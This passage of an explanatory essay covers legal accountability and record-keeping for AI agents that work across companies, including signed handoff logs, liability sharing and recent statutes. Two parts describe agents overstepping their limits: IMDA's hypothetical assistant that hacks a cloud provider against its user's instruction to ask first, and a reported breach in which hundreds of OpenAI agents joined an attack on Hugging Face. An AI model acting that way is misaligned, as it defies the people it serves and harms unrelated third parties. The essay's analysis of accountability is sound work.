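Every record includes an identifier for the whole claim and another for the event that led to the one recorded, so an investigator could start with the payment and work back to the customer's request. The last kind of record matters because permissions change. If the manager lowered the limit to $200 on 21 May, the desk still had authority to pay $240 the day before.

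An independent organisation could store the records, or each company could store its own and send copies to the companies it deals with. The second arrangement is probably easier to set up but requires more trust in each company.

Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026) build on this design in *Agent Accountability*, another Internet-Draft. They want separate answers to four questions about an action: whether the agent had permission, which accountable person authorised this exact action, what the agent did, and whether the software enforced its rules correctly. The answers can be linked by a digest, a short code computed from the exact contents of a record. In practice, any change to the contents changes the digest, so companies have to agree on a format first. For example, "12 May" and "12/05" produce different digests.

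The refund for the coat was below $500, so no employee approved it. The manager's general permission covers the refund, but the shop shouldn't present that permission as approval of this particular payment. In the July version of their draft, Mih and colleagues require software to reject an approval that someone signed afterwards and presented as an earlier one.

They also distinguish a *verified* signature from an *accepted* one. Anyone with the signer's public key can verify that the signature matches the record, but each company decides whether to trust the signer. Neither result means that the authorisation was sufficient. *Agent Principal Binding* (2026), a draft for comparing such proposals, likewise covers what limited conclusion a program may draw from a successful check.

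### What a signed record leaves open

Suppose every company at the refund desk adopted these proposals and the intake agent signed its form. The signature would be valid and the month would still be wrong. Different kinds of evidence settle different points:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent's signature | The holder of that agent's key issued a form with "12 May" | Whether the date is right |
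| Entry in a tamper-evident log | The form existed by a certain time and has not changed since | Whether a contradictory form exists elsewhere |
| Attestation of the software | Which program was running, and with what settings | Whether it reads creased receipts well |
| Digest of the photograph in the handoff | Which photograph the form referred to | Whether the policy agent opened it |
| Manager's signed delegation | The desk had permission to pay up to $500 | Whether this refund was justified |

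The first row is useful if the vendor later claims that its form had the correct month, because the shop can use the signature to prove otherwise. A signature is strong evidence of who issued a statement, even when the statement is false.

Missing records are harder to deal with. Mih and colleagues acknowledge that registering a record prevents later tampering but doesn't guarantee that every action was recorded. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. If the file store's log has no request for the photograph, the policy agent probably never opened it, provided the store reliably records every request.

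A complete set of signed records shows the order of events but doesn't prove what caused the loss. To apply the but-for test, someone still has to establish what the policy agent would have done with the right date.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The records most useful to an investigator are also the ones that companies and customers have the best reasons to keep private. A refund log can contain a customer's name, address, purchases and complaints. The agents' instructions may be a vendor's main trade secret. Yet in Chen and colleagues' tests, removing the agents' inputs and the system description made failures harder to attribute.

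Both Internet-Drafts would let companies register only a digest of a record and keep the contents elsewhere. In a dispute, an auditor can compare the contents with the digest. The digest conceals a long conversation well, but someone could work out a short entry such as a purchase date by computing the digest of every date in the year and looking for a match. Adding a secret random value to the entry before computing the digest prevents this.

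Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that registering even a digest of a record reveals that an interaction took place and roughly when. The identifiers that link the records can reveal which companies took part and how they divided the work, so a competitor might learn that the shop's vendor subcontracts its receipt reading. The vendor could replace its part of the chain with a code that only it can interpret, but the shop would then depend on the vendor to identify the subcontractor after a loss.

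Another option is to disclose less to each reader. In the scheme by Ramil and colleagues, a compliance auditor who only needs to know who owns an agent would see its identifier and owner, but not its model or performance. They also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. A vendor might prove that its receipt reader met an agreed accuracy target, but that would not show whether it read the coat receipt correctly.

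For most shops, a sealed record is probably the best compromise. The vendor keeps the full record of each claim, including its agents' instructions, and gives the shop a digest straight away. If the shop disputes a refund, the vendor shows the full record to an independent auditor, who checks it against the digest and reports only the facts that bear on the dispute. The digest would reveal any later editing, but it can't stop the vendor from deleting the record, so the contract has to specify how long the vendor must keep each record and what happens if the vendor can't produce it.

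## Which company answers for the agents

A record-keeping contract binds the vendor and the shop that signed it. A customer who loses money has signed no such contract and may not know which companies' agents handled the claim. The customer needs to know whom to sue, and the companies then need a way to divide the cost.

Suppose three companies supply the refund desk's agents, but the shop has hired only one of them, the intake vendor. For each claim, that vendor's agent picks a policy agent and a payment agent from an online directory, and today both belong to companies the shop has never dealt with. A customer returns a $240 coat on time. The intake agent records the return as a purchase, and the policy agent approves it without opening the receipt. The payment agent then takes $240 from the customer's bank account without asking for authorisation. The customer loses the $240 refund, the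 $240 withdrawn and $120 in overdraft fees, for a total of $600.

### The shop's promise

The customer's easiest claim is against the shop, which promised to refund returns within 30 days and still owes the money no matter whose software it used.

The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes a similar claim against Air Canada. In 2022, a traveller, Jake Moffatt, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him to book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days, and the airline refused him the discount. Before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own advice. The tribunal found this argument "remarkable", treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ruled in Moffatt's favour.

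*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small claims ruling about one chatbot on one company's site, so it has limited authority elsewhere. The law firm Dickinson Wright nevertheless expects American courts to reach the same result. Its paper *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that a leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The shop's customer also dealt only with the shop, so the same reasoning should apply.

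The shop can then try to recover the $600 from the intake vendor under their contract. The intake vendor can seek the money from the other two companies, but its only agreement with them may be the terms its agent accepted a few seconds before the charge.

### Recovering the whole loss from one company

If the shop has gone bankrupt, the customer has to seek compensation from the vendors. Suppose a court finds all three negligent and legally responsible for the same $600. Under *joint and several liability*, the customer can recover the full amount from any one of them, but no more than $600 in total. The customer might choose the policy vendor because it is the only one in the customer's country.

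The policy vendor pays $600 and then claims *contribution*, the division of a loss among the parties liable for it. If the court assigns 50% of the fault to the intake vendor, 30% to the policy vendor and 20% to the payment vendor, the policy vendor recovers $300 from the intake vendor and $120 from the payment vendor, leaving it with a net payment of $180.

The alternative is *several liability*, under which each company owes the customer only its own share. The customer still gets $600 if all three can pay, but has to collect it from three companies. The choice of rule matters much more if the intake vendor is bankrupt too:

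| Who bears the loss | All three can pay | Intake vendor bankrupt, joint and several | Intake vendor bankrupt, several only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake vendor | $300 | $0 | $0 |
| Policy vendor | $180 | $360 | $180 |
| Payment vendor | $120 | $240 | $120 |
| Customer | $0 | $0 | $300 |

In the middle column, the two remaining vendors split the missing $300 three to two, in proportion to their fault. If the law instead leaves the shortfall with whichever vendor paid the customer, the policy vendor bears $480 and the payment vendor $120.

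Joint liability can be hard on a company that was only slightly at fault, and many American states restrict it for that reason. Its defenders reply that the customer did nothing wrong, and that companies can investigate their partners before working with them. The second argument is weaker for the policy and payment vendors, which another company's agent brought together without asking them. It applies well to the intake vendor, which could have given its agent a list of approved partners.

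The customer still has to prove that at least one company is liable, but doesn't have to prove how the fault divides. The companies argue about that later, and they are more likely to have the logs. They could use Shapley shares, which would be $200 each here because it took all three mistakes to cause the loss. A court could also decide that one company was more careless than another, as in the 50–30–20 split.

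### What legislation settles

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The section bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from asserting as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability. According to PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*, it can also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault.

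The policy vendor therefore couldn't defend itself by saying its agent acted on its own, but it could cite the intake agent's wrong form. The customer must still show negligence, a broken contract or some other ground for a claim, because the statute alone does not make anyone liable.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for putting the directive into national law, and the rules cover products that reach the market after that date.

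Both the maker of a defective component and the maker of the finished product can be liable. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a court judging whether a product is defective should consider the foreseeable effect of other products likely to be used with it. This test suits agents that work together. Under it, a policy agent that accepts any form another agent sends may be defective, even if it works well with correct forms.

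If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim all of it from any of them. The Directive lets a manufacturer waive, by contract, its right to reclaim money afterwards from a micro or small company that supplied a defective software component. If the policy vendor is a five-person start-up with such a clause, a larger company that built the policy agent into its product would have to pay the start-up's share.

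A manufacturer is responsible for components that someone integrates or connects under its control, and authorising the integration or connection counts as control. The intake vendor designed its agent to connect to other companies' agents, so it arguably authorised each connection even though it didn't choose the particular partner. The rule is too new for courts to have settled the point.

However, the Directive would not help this customer, because it does not cover a purely financial loss such as a wrong charge. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The customer could use it if the desk's software had deleted family photographs while fetching the picture of the receipt.

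Article 25 of the EU's AI Act divides regulatory duties among companies in the supply chain, but it doesn't divide compensation. A company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate with that company and give it the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

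Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Some free and open-source components are exempt. This requirement is hard to meet when agents choose suppliers on the spot. A team of agents that screened job applicants would probably have to choose from suppliers that had already signed. Like the AI Act's duties on human oversight, these rules do not apply yet.

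### When agents choose their own partners

In June 2026, Anita Srinivasan argued on the website of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the law still assumes a single agent, with an identifiable developer and a human who authorised it. When one company's agent picks another company's agent during a task, no human has chosen the combination. She thinks this strains three legal doctrines.

Product liability has rules for component parts, but they assume that the manufacturer selected the parts in advance. Srinivasan asks whether the developer of an orchestrating agent has "assembled" a product if the developer never specified which agents the product would include. In Europe, the Directive's authorisation test gives a plausible answer. Her question is harder to answer in American law, although a developer that builds a system to select agents has decided how they will be selected.

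Another doctrine, *respondeat superior*, makes an employer pay for wrongs that an employee commits at work. Srinivasan argues that it applies only when a principal authorised the agent's actions, and that the chain of authority breaks when agents delegate across companies. Treating software as an instrument avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to identify a tool's employer. But the policy agent is then a tool of both the company that operates it and the company whose agent called it, and a court still has to decide whether either or both used it carelessly.

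Her third concern is joint liability. If nobody recorded what the agents sent each other, a claimant may be unable to prove which one caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault. This seems to be the strongest part of her argument. Under joint liability, the customer doesn't have to show how the fault is divided, but if the payment vendor's only defence is that it received a properly authorised order, the customer needs the order to rebut that defence.

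Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 does not specify which of several companies loses the defence that "the AI did it". The statute's wording suggests that they all do, since each of the three vendors developed or used an AI system. The statute leaves open how they should share the loss.

She proposes a legal duty to log every handoff and a standard way to identify each agent's developer. Technical proposals for cross-company records of this kind already exist. She also wants explicit rules for allocating liability and mentions three options: joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

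The presumption would be the easiest option for the overcharged customer to use, because it identifies one company to sue. But that could be the wrong company. If the shop had bought an orchestrating agent and configured it to accept any partner without approval, the shop's settings might have contributed more to the overcharge than the developer's code. A presumption against whoever controls the choice of partners would fit such cases better.

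### The case for adapting existing law

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials to consider the same problem. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports that a majority thought contract and negligence law could handle many cases with some adaptation. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which have an interest in the answer, although the paper states that its views are not those of members' institutions.

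The majority was confident partly because negligence usually depends on whether a company could foresee the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that loses money by stealing from other users' accounts. Its owner might not have foreseen theft, but could certainly have foreseen a financial loss. Similarly, the intake vendor can foresee that a badly chosen partner may take a customer's money, even if it can't predict which partner or which mistake. Some members went further and argued that companies know agents behave unpredictably, so they accept that risk when they give an agent more freedom.

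The group tested this reasoning on a harder case. Alice asks her personal assistant agent to book a popular class at midnight. The agent can't open a document with her details because the cloud provider's service is down, so it breaks into the provider's servers. The break-in causes further downtime and exposes other people's data, which leads to identity theft. Alice had told the agent to ask before any high-impact action, but its recorded reasoning shows it decided she was asleep and the class might fill up.

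Negligence law might leave the victims with nothing. The company that supplied the assistant has no relationship with the cloud provider's other customers, and a duty of care to them could amount to a duty to the whole world. A court might also think hacking too remote a consequence of booking a class. And Alice, the supplier and the model's developer may all have taken reasonable care.

Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would protect victims better. The group considered a scheme in which the model developer, the system provider and the company deploying the agent would share liability from the start. A victim could claim against any of them without waiting for a long technical dispute to end. The company that paid could later recover the others' shares through contribution proceedings, which would divide liability partly according to how much control each company had.

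Members disagreed about whether this would be wise. It could expose companies to unlimited losses, make users less careful, and treat a company that tested its agent the same as one that didn't. The last objection is weaker if shares depend on fault, since a careful company would recover most of what it paid from a careless one. But if every company was careful, there is no fault to divide, and somebody still has to pay. The group discussed capping losses and limiting the scheme to consumers or high-risk uses, but recommended no particular policy.

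At a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm praised the common law's ability to handle new situations but also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Existing law is probably enough for the refund desk as long as the shop can pay. It leaves the widest gap for people like the cloud provider's customers, who have no contract with anyone in the chain.

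### Terms that pass the loss to customers

Even companies that have contracts may have to bear the loss themselves. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The providers generally gave users the rights to the tools' output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and legal.

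They differed in how much financial risk they passed on:

| Provider | What the terms assign |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users must check outputs. Some business customers get protection against claims over outputs, but lose it if they disabled or ignored safety features |
| GitHub Copilot | Users must ensure that suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights |
| Anthropic (consumer terms) | Use is at the customer's own risk, and total liability is limited to the amount paid or $100, whichever is greater |
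| Replit | Users must cover Replit's losses from their use of the platform |
| Cursor | Users must cover claims over unauthorised use, broken laws or content they submit |
| JetBrains | Users must cover claims over their inputs and outputs, including in combination with other data |

Treude points out that these terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act. That is reasonable when a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it, but harder to justify when an agent makes dozens of changes on its own. The comparison covers coding tools, and some of the terms are for consumers, so a company buying a refund agent might negotiate better terms. But Dickinson Wright describes a major provider whose updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

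Such a clause could change the earlier division of the $600. Suppose the intake vendor compensates the customer and claims the policy vendor's 30% share ($180). If the policy vendor's terms cap its liability at $100, the intake vendor probably recovers only $100 and bears the other $80. If the terms require the intake vendor to cover any claim arising from its use of the policy agent, the intake vendor may recover nothing.

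Those terms can bind the intake vendor even if none of its employees read them. According to Dickinson Wright, a uniform law in nearly every American state recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no human reviewed the deal. Singapore's courts took a similar view in *Quoine v B2C2*, where a glitch had caused trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court considered what the programmer knew when writing the program and held the trades binding. IMDA doubts that this reasoning applies easily to AI agents, which can make choices their programmers never considered. Until courts settle the question, a company that lets its agent choose partners should also limit the terms the agent may accept.

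None of these clauses binds the overcharged customer, who didn't agree to them. A vendor can use them to move the loss to another company, but not to cancel the customer's claim. Clauses in the shop's own terms can bind the customer, though consumer law often restricts them. In Singapore, for instance, the Unfair Contract Terms Act limits some disclaimers.

### One company behind hundreds of agents

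The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 involved far more agents than the refund desk did, but they all came from one company, OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI attributed the activity mainly to a research model it used only internally.

These findings show which agents took part and identify the main model behind them. They don't give each agent a share of the damage, but a claim against OpenAI wouldn't need one. OpenAI built the agents and ran the test, so it would pay however fault was divided among 700 of them. If another laboratory had supplied half of the agents, the two companies would have had good reason to work out which agents did what.

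OpenAI answered for the incident publicly in writing but was less available for questioning. It acknowledged that its agents had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, published a technical report and said it had notified dozens of third parties about this and other activity by its agents. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined his invitation. The company said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before. METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify, and *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he called for companies to disclose more about such incidents. By Bovens's standard, accountability also involves questions and consequences, so a written report alone is only part of it.

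Courts may impose consequences on AI companies. Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits against OpenAI. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued the company under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the case, citing its published report, its slower development and its decision to hold back a model that didn't meet its safety standards. Florida's attorney general sued both OpenAI and Altman personally, seeking limits on how the company develops and advertises its models.

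Intent is a serious obstacle in cases like these. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits *intentional* unauthorised access and lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. It is hard to show that a company intended a break-in it didn't know its agents were carrying out.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, is meant to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but failed to add reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

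In the Hugging Face breach, the outcome of the second test would probably depend on the safeguards. OpenAI could hardly claim that it had no reason to expect hacking, since its own evaluation had called for it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

The bill is not law, and if the current Congress doesn't pass it, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it on 18 November among proposals for the Congress that convenes in January 2027. Democrats will control that Congress, but President Trump has resisted measures that might hold back the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Because the bill concerns hacking, even if it passes,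 the customer with the $240 coat would still have to rely on the shop's promise or prove that one of three unfamiliar companies had been careless.
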